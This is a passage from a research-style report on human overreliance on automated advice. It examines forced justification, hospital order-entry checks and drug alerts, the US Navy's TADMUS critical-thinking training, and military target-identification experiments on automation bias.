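Requiring reasons therefore encourages checking only to the extent that inventing a reason is harder than reporting one found by checking. In the earlier example, checking gained the user 12 cents and took effort she valued at 20 cents. If inventing a reason takes 15 cents of effort and reporting one takes 3, checking takes only 8 cents more effort than not checking, so it is worthwhile. If she can copy a sentence from the AI's explanation for 3 cents of effort, the difference stays at 20 cents, and she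 still accepts the answer without checking but has to type more.

This suggests that explanations and forced justification can work against each other, because an on-screen explanation gives users a ready-made reason to agree. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the related objection that forcing functions in general may delay the recommendation, but the information they provide still explains only the machine's decision. Users get little help in judging the alternatives, so someone who must justify an answer is given reasons for the AI's choice but has to find reasons for any other herself.

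A better question is one the user can't answer from the explanation alone. She can answer "Why do you accept this?" by repeating the explanation. "Which detail of this case would be hardest to explain if the recommendation were wrong?" sounds critical, but it also points her toward evidence in the recommendation's favour. To answer "Which detail fits the recommendation worst?", she has to search the case for evidence against the AI. This resembles the medical exercise described earlier, in which doctors struck out the detail that had led them to their diagnosis and thought again. No experiment discussed here compares these wordings, but the assumptions and what-if results show that the choice of question can matter.

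People also give better reasons when they are held accountable for being right. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave participants a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. They studied errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's wrong directive even though better information contradicts it. Errors of commission are overreliance in the sense used here. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

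The researchers traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance. They traced errors of commission partly to users failing to take other information into account and partly to users believing that the aid had better judgment. That belief limits what requiring reasons can do, because a user can sincerely answer that "the system is usually right", which is sometimes a good reason, without checking the case.

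Accountability for accuracy raises *B*, the formula's term for the value of being right, because it rewards only correct decisions. A compulsory text box rewards users for writing something, so if nobody reads the entry or compares it with the outcome, the easiest acceptable sentence is good enough. A supervisor could combine the two by checking a sample of written reasons against what later turned out to be true. That would be easy for diagnoses that a laboratory test can confirm and much harder for predictions of violence, because a patient who is detained as dangerous may never get the chance to prove the prediction wrong.

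Another way to keep people from adopting the AI's reasons is to ask for theirs first. *AI help me think but for myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for investment decisions. One only made recommendations, while the other, ExtendAI, took the user's own rationale and built on it. ExtendAI fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommending assistant took less mental effort and offered more new ideas. The last finding points to a weakness of ExtendAI's approach, which is that an AI that starts from the user's reasoning may stay within it, much as the language models in the clinical experiments left out diagnoses that the physician had not considered.

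Which decisions require a reason also matters. Requiring users to justify both accepting and rejecting the AI's answer adds work to both choices. If they must justify only rejection, as hospital software often requires when a doctor overrides an alert, agreeing is easier even for someone who has checked the case and found a mistake. This rule can discourage careless overrides, but it also encourages overreliance.

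## Hospital ordering systems that demand confirmation, re-entry or a reason

Hospitals have used friction in their software for years. When clinicians order drugs, tests or scans on a computer, the system may ask them to confirm the patient's identity or warn them about a dangerous prescription. The interruptions described here follow fixed rules, such as a warning whenever two particular drugs appear together, and do not use machine learning. They are useful evidence because clinicians dealt with them for months while treating real patients, whereas most experiments on AI advice consist of one short session.

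### Ordering for the wrong patient

A busy clinician can easily place an order in the wrong patient's record. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (2026) describes a clinician who ordered psychotropic drugs for a newborn after mistaking him for his mother. The clinician usually knows whom she means to treat and only needs to notice which record is open, so an interruption should work well against this error.

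Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, first found a way to count orders placed for the wrong patient. They searched for orders that a clinician had placed, quickly withdrawn and then placed for a different patient. Of 223 such events, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They used this measure to estimate that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders and says that one inpatient in 37 had an order meant for someone else.

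The researchers then randomized clinicians to a control group or to one of two identity checks. The trial ran from December 2010 to June 2011 and covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions:

| | What the clinician had to do | Odds of a wrong-patient order compared with control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One-click confirmation | Click to confirm the name, gender and age on the screen | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
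| Re-entry | Type the patient's initials, gender and age to open the order screen | 0.60 (0.50–0.71) |

Because wrong-patient orders are rare, these odds ratios mean about 16% fewer errors with a click and 40% fewer with re-entry. Re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each session (Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues, 2016, *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*). A single click presumably added less.

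### Why typing worked better than clicking

Clicking to confirm is the same movement for every patient, so a clinician can learn to do it without reading the name. Initials and ages differ between patients, so to type them she has to remember whom she means to treat or look at the screen. If she types the intended patient's details while the wrong record is open, they probably won't match and the software can stop her, whereas a click gives it nothing to compare with the record.

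Re-entry can still become automatic if the answer is on the screen. Lombardi and colleagues installed a similar check in a Bronx emergency department, where clinicians had to type the patient's initials and year of birth. These details remained visible behind the prompt, and the researchers suspected that some clinicians copied them without thinking about who the patient was. But staff also said the prompt made them notice that they had the wrong patient before they typed anything, so some of the benefit may have come from the interruption itself.

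In that department, wrong-patient orders fell 35%, from about six a week to four. The eight-week pilot had no randomized control group and recorded only about 32 errors, so chance could account for much of the fall. The check added 6.2 seconds per session at first but only 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were used to it. These clinicians may have been typing faster or checking less carefully.

Re-entry also took more time than a click, and Adelman's trial can't separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of having to type. NEJM Journal Watch describes a check in five New York emergency departments that made doctors wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. This figure isn't directly comparable with Adelman's 40% because the setting and study design were different, but it suggests a short pause may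 have helped.

### What a few seconds cost

The New York check added an average of 2.1 minutes to a doctor's shift and took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each wrong-patient order it prevented, which works out to one prevented order about every 43 shifts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of those orders would have harmed someone.

The error counts don't measure harm to patients, because they include only mistakes that clinicians noticed and corrected within minutes. For this reason, a reviewer quoted in the *Measure Worksheet*, an assessment by the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of healthcare quality, called the link to poor outcomes unclear. The measure's developers reply that these near misses have the same causes as errors that reach patients, so preventing one should prevent the other. This is plausible for wrong-patient orders, but the count would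 also fall if completing an identity check made clinicians less likely to notice a mistake afterwards.

Some hospitals have reduced wrong-patient orders without asking clinicians to do anything extra. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) studied 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department. Clinicians placed 133 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 when the record showed the patient's photograph and 186 when it did not. After adjustment for differences such as how urgently patients needed care, the odds of such an error were 43% lower with a photograph. The researchers did not randomize patients, and the sickest were less likely to have a photograph, so the adjustment may have missed other differences. Columbia University reports that errors in a neonatal intensive care unit fell by 36% after staff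 replaced names like "Babygirl Jackson" with names like "Wendysgirl Jackson".

These results support the argument from the maze experiments that people check more when checking is easy. If designers can make errors obvious, they may not need to slow users down.

### A warning that delayed treatment

Unlike an identity check, a drug warning implies that the clinician's choice of treatment may be wrong. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial, published in 2010, of a warning that was hard to get past. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomized nearly 2,000 clinicians at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals into two groups. For one group, a "nearly hard stop" blocked an order for either drug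 if the patient was already on the other. For the other group, a pharmacist phoned to warn them, which was the existing practice.

Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacist or by entering on the screen that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers counted the warning as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the alert would have appeared.

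The researchers also found four patients whose treatment had suffered:

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- One patient received warfarin a day late.
- Another patient received warfarin three days late.

The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early, after six months according to Penn Medicine. The board had earlier been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

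The alerts in the hard-stop group concerned 52 patients, so about one in 13 had treatment delayed or omitted. The number who avoided bleeding is unknown. Strom and Schinnar write that the trial did not establish whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and that finding out would require following up the patients who received both drugs. The 10-minute measure doesn't show whether a clinician found a safer treatment or gave up on a necessary drug.

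The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It directed clinicians to the pharmacy if a patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic read only that the order would go through once they had stopped the antibiotic. A clinician whose patient needed both drugs would not have learned from this that she could phone the pharmacist about the warfarin.

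A hard stop, like a rule that requires a reason only for overrides, makes the machine's recommendation harder to reject, so it can increase overreliance when the warning is wrong for the patient. A block on accepting AI advice could also cause delays if the advice is to start an urgent treatment.

Most alerts do not seem to cause such problems. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies. Almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported improvements there too. Besides the Pennsylvania delays, the review mentions a rise in surgical infections after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

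### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see many warnings often stop reading them carefully. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) defines alert fatigue as a high rate of overrides together with a shift from deliberate thinking to mental shortcuts. It cites a study of British nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported losing more vigilance and overriding more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports, and nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts.

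*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. A high rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless, because many warnings are not worth following. The same review describes a hospital where each admission produced an average of 48 alerts, of which 92% later proved clinically insignificant. If only 8 alerts in 100 matter, a clinician who overrides 87 of every 100 could be following all 8 of the important ones or none of them.

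Dismissing unimportant alerts can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clinicians who routinely override false alarms may miss an alert that could prevent harm. People who mostly receive good advice could form the opposite habit and approve everything, as a military officer might after accepting a long run of proposed targets.

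Narrower alerts may avoid some of this. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports on alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024 and slightly lower in between, so clinicians as a group showed no sign of tiring of the alerts.

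Clinicians also overrode the alerts selectively. Calculated from the published counts, the override rate was 60% for patients with a previous record of such painkillers and 4% for everyone else. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could take it again. Whether or not that was safe, dismissing every alert out of habit would not have produced such a large difference.

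### The reasons clinicians give

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined the reasons clinicians gave for overriding an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and had to choose a reason from a list:

| Reason chosen | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review chart | 188 |
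| Will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Other | 81 |
| Will order different dose | 11 |

In 88% of overrides, the clinician promised to measure, read or discuss something later. Repeating a high blood pressure reading before changing treatment is often sensible, but "Will review chart" suggests that the clinician had not yet considered the information needed to judge the alert. The menu made such answers easy to give, a weakness one would expect from laboratory studies of forced justification. A hospital could check whether clinicians keep these promises by looking for a second reading in the record.

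Clinicians also typed 98 comments. Some gave a specific reason, such as the patient being unable to tolerate the recommended drug. Others disagreed with the recommendation, left the decision to another doctor or complained that the alert disrupted their work. The comments about intolerance are the most useful, because the hospital can check them and stop showing the alert for those patients.

Asking for a fact about the patient may work better than asking for a justification. Lambert (2022) tested alerts that prompted clinicians to record a diagnosis matching the drug they were ordering. A drug ordered for the wrong patient will often have no matching diagnosis, so the prompt might expose the mistake. Clinicians recorded more diagnoses, and the rate at which they abandoned an order and placed it for another patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. Some had probably noticed they were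 in the wrong record. But the number of orders they placed and then withdrew changed only slightly, so it is unclear whether the prompts reduced the errors that got through.

### Making friction last

Adelman's trial gives the best evidence that a forcing step should be hard to complete without thinking. The re-entry step appeared at every ordering session and still prevented errors over about six months, so a step that changes with each patient may not need to be rare. The closest equivalent in an AI system is a commit-first design, because the software can compare the user's answer with its own. That comparison is less decisive than checking re-entered details against the open patient record, because the AI's recommendation may itself be wrong.

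Warnings need to be rare, because people keep reading them only if enough of them matter. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and introduced more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept them. But the Pennsylvania alert became less effective after the first three months, even though it was rare. The 55 clinicians who triggered it saw an average of only three or four alerts each, so repetition can hardly explain the decline. Clinicians may have learned from colleagues how to get past the block, or the decline may have been partly chance.

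In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously". His example of a suitable use is blocking a prescription of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. A hard stop is easier to defend there because hardly any patient would need an exception.

Where exceptions are likely, clinicians need an override they can find and use quickly. During testing of the Bronx system, a fault prevented clinicians who had entered the wrong details from ordering anything for that patient for the rest of the visit. The staff found and fixed it, but in an emergency it could have been more dangerous than the errors the check was meant to prevent.

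A warning can still work when clinicians have a quick way past it. In the Pennsylvania trial, clinicians could override the block on screen by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent the specified pneumonia, and they did so for only seven alerts. Designers can similarly name the legitimate exceptions on screen and keep a phone line for cases they did not foresee. They should also monitor how often clinicians use each route, since a sudden rise could mean that clinicians are evading the warning or that it is blocking treatment patients need.

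## A US Navy method for deciding when to stop and think

After the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy tried teaching officers to judge which cases were worth stopping for, whereas hospital software interrupts a clinician whenever an order matches a prewritten rule. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. This was underreliance, so a step that only made the crew more sceptical of the machine would not have helped.

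*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) traces the TADMUS research program to the congressional investigation of the shootdown, which suggested that emotional stress may have played a part. The program also had to consider the opposite mistake of failing to recognise a real threat, as the crew of another US warship, the Stark, had done. Telling officers always to think longer could make that mistake more likely.

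### The quick test

Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) based the method in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* on interviews with naval officers. They analysed nine incidents in which officers had to decide whether to fire on a contact (a ship or aircraft on the sensors) without knowing its intent, then compared how more and less experienced officers had handled similar situations.

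Officers mostly work by recognition. In an analysis that Morrison and colleagues cite, 87% of the exchanges involved in assessing a situation matched events to something familiar, and only 12% built a new explanation. Cohen, Freeman and Wolf (1996), in *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making*, describe critical thinking as a supplement to recognition. An officer first recognises a pattern, then looks for flaws in that first assessment if there is reason to. The quick test is how she decides whether to look. She should probably act at once unless all three of these conditions hold:

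- The risk of delay is acceptable.
- A mistake would be costly.
- The situation is unfamiliar or doesn't quite make sense.

This is conditional friction, since the officer spends extra time only on cases that warrant it. She decides which ones do from the case itself, whereas the scheme for dividing time among invoices relied on the machine's confidence. The three conditions correspond to the terms in the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile, (*q* − *p*) × *B* > *c*. The harm from a mistake is part of *B*, and the risk of delay is part of *c*. In an unfamiliar situation, more thought is likely to improve the answer, so *q* − *p* is large. The formula allows very high stakes to justify a second look at a case that seems almost routine. A strict checklist would not, although Cohen and colleagues also describe the quick test as a balance.

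The interviews suggested that experience changes how officers judge each condition. Less experienced officers stopped thinking and prepared to shoot once their ship was within the official range of the contact's weapons. More experienced officers considered the distance at which this enemy had fired in the past, visibility, and what the aircraft would have to do before launching, such as changing altitude. They also prepared their defences and chose tripwires (events that would trigger an immediate response), which gave them more time to think.

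Experienced officers also considered a wider range of consequences of a mistake, including an international incident and damage to their own careers. And they were quicker to notice when a contact matched only part of a familiar pattern, such as an attack. A junior officer might see an aircraft off the commercial routes heading fast toward the ship and conclude that it was attacking. A senior officer would also notice that it was too far away to have detected the ship.

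A ship's location can leave its crew no time to deliberate. Johnston, Paris and Smith point out in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that a hostile aircraft in the Persian Gulf can often fire on a ship before leaving its own country's airspace. The rules of engagement they describe required the crew to verify that the aircraft had left that airspace before warning it. Under the quick test, an officer in this position may have to act on her first assessment, and any deliberation has to happen before the aircraft appears.

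### One aircraft, step by step

If the quick test favours thinking, the officer follows a cycle that Cohen and colleagues call STEP: build a story, test it, evaluate it, and plan for being wrong. In one incident they use as an example, an aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low, slowly and in a straight line. It emitted no radar signals and did not answer the ship's electronic request to identify itself as a friend.

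The quick test would favour stopping to think here, because the aircraft's slow speed gave the crew some time, shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft would be a disaster, and the evidence conflicted.

**Story.** The officer supposes that the assessment "hostile" is correct and works out what else would have to be true. A complete story explains why the country would attack, why it would choose this ship and send this aircraft, how the aircraft located the ship, and how it will get into position to fire. In the interviews, less experienced officers often considered only speed, altitude, range and heading. Here the aircraft's origin, low altitude and silence all fitted an attack, but its slow speed did not.

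**Test.** An officer should not drop an assessment just because some evidence conflicts with it, since no assessment fits all the evidence in an ambiguous situation. She tries to explain the conflict with an exercise called the crystal ball. She imagines that an infallible crystal ball has declared one of her conclusions wrong, even though the observations behind it are accurate, and explains how that could be. She then imagines that the ball rejects her explanation, and she has to find another.

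The conclusion in question was that such a slow aircraft could not be attacking. The officer responsible for air defence made himself imagine that it was, and considered four explanations:

| Why an attacker might fly slowly | What the officer concluded |
|---|---|
| The pilot was looking for the ship by eye | Unlikely, because the aircraft was flying straight and not in a search pattern |
| The pilot already had intelligence on the ship's position | Doubtful, because the aircraft was not heading directly for the ship |
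| The pilot was searching by radar | Ruled out, because the ship detected no radar signals |
| The pilot planned to fire blind | Impossible to check, but implausible |

**Evaluate.** The officer then judges how much she has to assume to keep believing the story. In this case, the hostile story depended on a pilot firing blind. Believing the aircraft was friendly required her to assume less, because friendly pilots sometimes switched off their identification transponders before flying near hostile territory and forgot to turn them back on.

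**Plan.** The officer held fire but prepared for the possibility that he was wrong. He warned the aircraft by directing the ship's fire-control radar at it, and the pilot immediately switched on the transponder, which identified the aircraft as friendly.

Instructors can use the same exercise to challenge a belief that a contact is harmless. In another incident, two Iranian fighters circled an airfield in daylight, which did not look like an attack. In training, the instructor says that the fighters are hostile and asks trainees to explain the circling. Trainees suggest that the fighters are creating a diversion or waiting for others to join them. The instructor then says that the fighters are not hostile, and trainees suggest a radar test, a broken radio or harassment. The crew can check some of these explanations and prepare for others. In the real incident, the captain decided that the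 fighters were harassing his ship, but he still put its defences on high alert.

An imaginative officer can rationalize almost anything, a risk that forced justification shares. Evaluation is the safeguard, but Cohen and colleagues don't say how many assumptions a story can need before officers should reject it, so officers have to use their judgment. The incidents also come from officers' recollections, often of decisions that turned out well, so they can't show how often the same reasoning would let an attacker get too close.

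### Training naval officers

Cohen and colleagues tested the training at two Navy schools. In the first study, 40 officers at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Rhode Island had 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed difficulties in their jobs. In the second, which had no control group, 35 officers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, about half of them from the Navy, had four hours of training, with simulator practice, over two weeks. Officers in both studies averaged nine and a half years of military service.

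Each officer played the tactical action officer, who decides how to respond to contacts, in one simulated scenario before the training and another afterwards. The researchers paused each scenario three times. At each pause, officers assessed a contact's intent, proposed alternatives, listed evidence against an assessment chosen by the researchers, and said what they would do. A retired senior officer who had designed the scenarios supplied the reference answers.

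| | Study 1, untrained | Study 1, trained | Study 2, before training | Study 2, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence noticed per pause | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Alternative assessments per pause | 3.3 | 3.6 (not significant) | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Made a contingency plan for firing | 6% | 13% | – | – |
| Agreed with the expert, one scenario | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% |

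The clearest effect of the training was that officers noticed more conflicting evidence, with an increase of more than 50% in both studies. In the second study, they also considered a wider range of factors. The share of their arguments about a contact's movements fell from 61% to 51%, as they thought more about other factors, such as its goals and capabilities. The additional ideas were not noticeably worse. The expert, who did not know which answers came from trained officers, rated the arguments 5.3 out of 10 before training and 5.4 afterwards.

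The evidence that decisions improved is weaker. In each study, agreement with the expert improved in one of the two scenarios and did not change in the other. In the second study, the improvement was significant at only the first of the three pauses, and practice could explain part of it because there was no control group. In the first study, about half the officers faced each scenario after training, so the rise from 43% to 77% comes from comparing roughly 20 trained officers with 10 untrained ones.

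In that scenario, an approaching contact might have been taking part in a search and rescue, or using one as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more inclined to treat it as hostile, send fighters toward it and direct fire-control radar at it. Trained officers, like the expert, were more inclined to offer help. Neither difference in actions was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Officers who had become slower to call any contact hostile would also have agreed with the expert more often here, but that habit would be dangerous in a case like the Stark's.

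Training did not make officers less confident. The gap in confidence between their preferred assessment and the next best grew by 12.5% in the first study and 20% in the second, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, reports a test of an Army version that also found no loss of confidence. This suggests that training in critical thinking does not make officers indecisive. But the Navy figures are averages over both scenarios, and officers' agreement with the expert improved in only one. If training did make officers more confident, some of that added confidence may not have been justified.

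The studies are least informative about the quick test itself. The researchers paused the action and told officers to look for conflicting evidence and alternatives, so officers did not have to decide whether to stop and think. The scenarios also contained fewer contacts and more ambiguity than usual, to make critical thinking more appropriate. Cohen and colleagues used explicit questions so that trained and untrained officers would know equally well what the researchers wanted, which makes the comparison fairer. But the results cannot show whether trained officers would stop to think in the right cases, or act quickly in the others, if nobody paused the action for them.

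### A display of evidence for and against

Training relies on officers remembering what to do under stress, but in earlier TADMUS tests experienced teams had trouble remembering even basic facts. They confused contact 7003 with contact 7033, or recalled a climbing aircraft as descending, and careful reasoning helps little when it starts from errors like these. Some teams also kept their first threat assessment regardless of what they learned later.

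Morrison and colleagues therefore built a prototype display for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. It plotted each contact's past altitude and range, showed which responses were due, and ranked contacts by priority. One panel, "Basis for Assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a contact, what was still unknown, and what the officers would have to assume to accept that assessment. For example, they might have to assume that an aircraft was armed to treat it as a threat, which would give them a reason to send a friendly aircraft to look.

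The panel showed the evidence for and against the system's own threat assessment, unlike an explanation that only supports a recommendation. It was meant to make reasons for doubt easier to see, much as the highlighted route did in the maze experiments. The officers could ignore the panel, so it was not a cognitive forcing function.

Eight expert teams tried an early version of the display. Each team ran two simulated peacekeeping scenarios with it and two with only their usual equipment. With the display, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late in one, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or direct fire-control radar at more contacts. Better information seems to have made them faster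 without making them more aggressive.

This is good evidence for the display as a whole, but not for the list of evidence alone. The researchers lacked the resources to test the panels separately, and the officers mostly looked at other panels, especially the contact summary and the plot of altitude and range. The officers rated the list highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, and said it helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time. But the reported results do not include a count of such attacks, so the panel's main purpose remained untested. The officers also asked to be able to override the system's priorities and threat assessments.

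Johnston and colleagues later planned to compare eight six-person teams that had the display and training that included critical thinking with eight that had neither. That comparison could show whether the package worked, but not how much the critical-thinking method contributed.

### From a crew's assessment to a machine's

The method is a way for a crew to check an assessment it has formed from its own sensors. These studies did not test it on recommendations from a machine-learning system. Cohen and colleagues described related training for helicopter pilots, who learned to monitor a decision aid's reliability and adjust how they used it according to their trust in it, the stakes and the time available. They also mentioned work on aids for automated target recognition, but gave no results for either.

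Some of the method should carry over to AI recommendations. An officer could imagine that a recommended target is wrong and explain how the system might still have selected it. She needs the underlying evidence to test her explanations. The air defence officer could reject his explanations because he knew the aircraft's course and could tell that its radar was silent. An officer who sees only a label and a confidence score can think of reasons for an error but has little to test them against.

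The quick test may be harder to transfer. It depends on noticing that a case is unusual, and a system that presents every target in the same format may make an unusual case look routine. Current proposals to slow down only some targeting decisions therefore also need to specify who or what will detect the unusual cases.

The crystal ball would also have to make people question both their own assessments and the machine's output. If the crew of the Vincennes had imagined that their assessment was wrong, the Aegis identification would have pointed them to the right explanation. An exercise that only had them look for faults in the machine's output could have made them more confident in their mistake.

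## Target-identification experiments with soldiers, cadets and civilians

In some experiments on military targeting, people abandon correct judgments because a machine disagrees with them. In others, they ignore the machine or trust it less than a human analyst. Friction that makes people rely less on a machine can help in the first case but do harm in the second. Several of these experiments had everyone judge the target before hearing any advice, so they show how people behave under a commit-first design, although the researchers did not set out to test one.

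### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could compare features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail with a guide.

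After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, participants faced ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and something obscured part of the aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things about the adviser:

- It was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- It had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.
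- Its advice was either right or wrong.

These combinations make eight conditions. In a ninth, no advice arrived and participants could not revise their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question will contradict a participant in half the rounds, regardless of the participant's skill. If nobody abandoned an answer that the adviser had endorsed, participants therefore gave way in about 46% of disagreements. They gave way slightly more often in the harder rounds and when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. A well-tested human persuaded more people than a well-tested algorithm, but the reverse was true of partly tested advisers, so there was no general aversion to algorithms.

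The paper's best-known result is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after an algorithm's advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background from their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience with AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The researchers concluded that complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

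Switching doesn't measure overreliance, though, because the 23% includes people who accepted good advice as well as those who accepted bad advice. A group that switches less may be better at spotting errors or more stubborn. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

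### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025, and this time separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted switching to an algorithm's wrong answer as automation bias, and not switching to its right answer as algorithm aversion. They measured both using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

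| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after any advice, all rounds | 23% | 14% |
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, share of all easier rounds with an algorithm | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| Did not switch after the algorithm's right answer, share of all easier rounds with an algorithm | 45% | 44% |

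The rates of 9.0% for civilians and 3.9% for cadets understate overreliance, because their denominator appears to include rounds in which the algorithm was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The adjusted estimates of 18% and 8% are closer to an overreliance rate. Either way, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, and the difference was statistically significant.

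Kahn and colleagues' finding that aversion was much more common than bias among both cadets and civilians does not show that either group distrusted algorithms. About half the rounds had right advice, so 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds in which aversion was possible. Most cadets had probably identified the aircraft correctly before the algorithm agreed with them. They had no reason to switch, but the measure still seems to count them as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. Cadets switched about as often for a human adviser as for an algorithm, which is better evidence of their attitudes to AI.

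Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and in high-stakes decisions may explain why cadets did better, though they say they cannot prove it. Their data give little support to the AI part of this explanation. Cadets scored higher on AI background, but that score did not predict overreliance once the analysis accounted for group. Cadets were also far better at recognising aircraft. Civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, where guessing would give 50%, and people who can't do a task have little reason to prefer their own answer. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the five yes-or-no practice questions measure skill only roughly. The groups also differed in sex (72% of cadets were men, against 43% of civilians), and the civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets.

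Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the young civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgment, since evidence of testing is a sound reason to trust a system. But in this experiment, the adviser described as extensively tested was also right only half the time. The people best at taking reliability claims into account will also be the most vulnerable to false or outdated ones.

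### Reversals after random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher overreliance. Participants imagined that they were operating an armed drone, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had unlimited time to recall which symbol it had carried.

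Participants first gave their own answer and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered and rated their confidence again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and participants were not told during the task which answers were correct. The first experiment used a university sample of 135 people, and the second recruited 423 online.

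| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about the missile when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

People kept their answer at least 97% of the time when the robot agreed. When it disagreed, most changed their answer, and in the second experiment their final answers were less accurate than chance.

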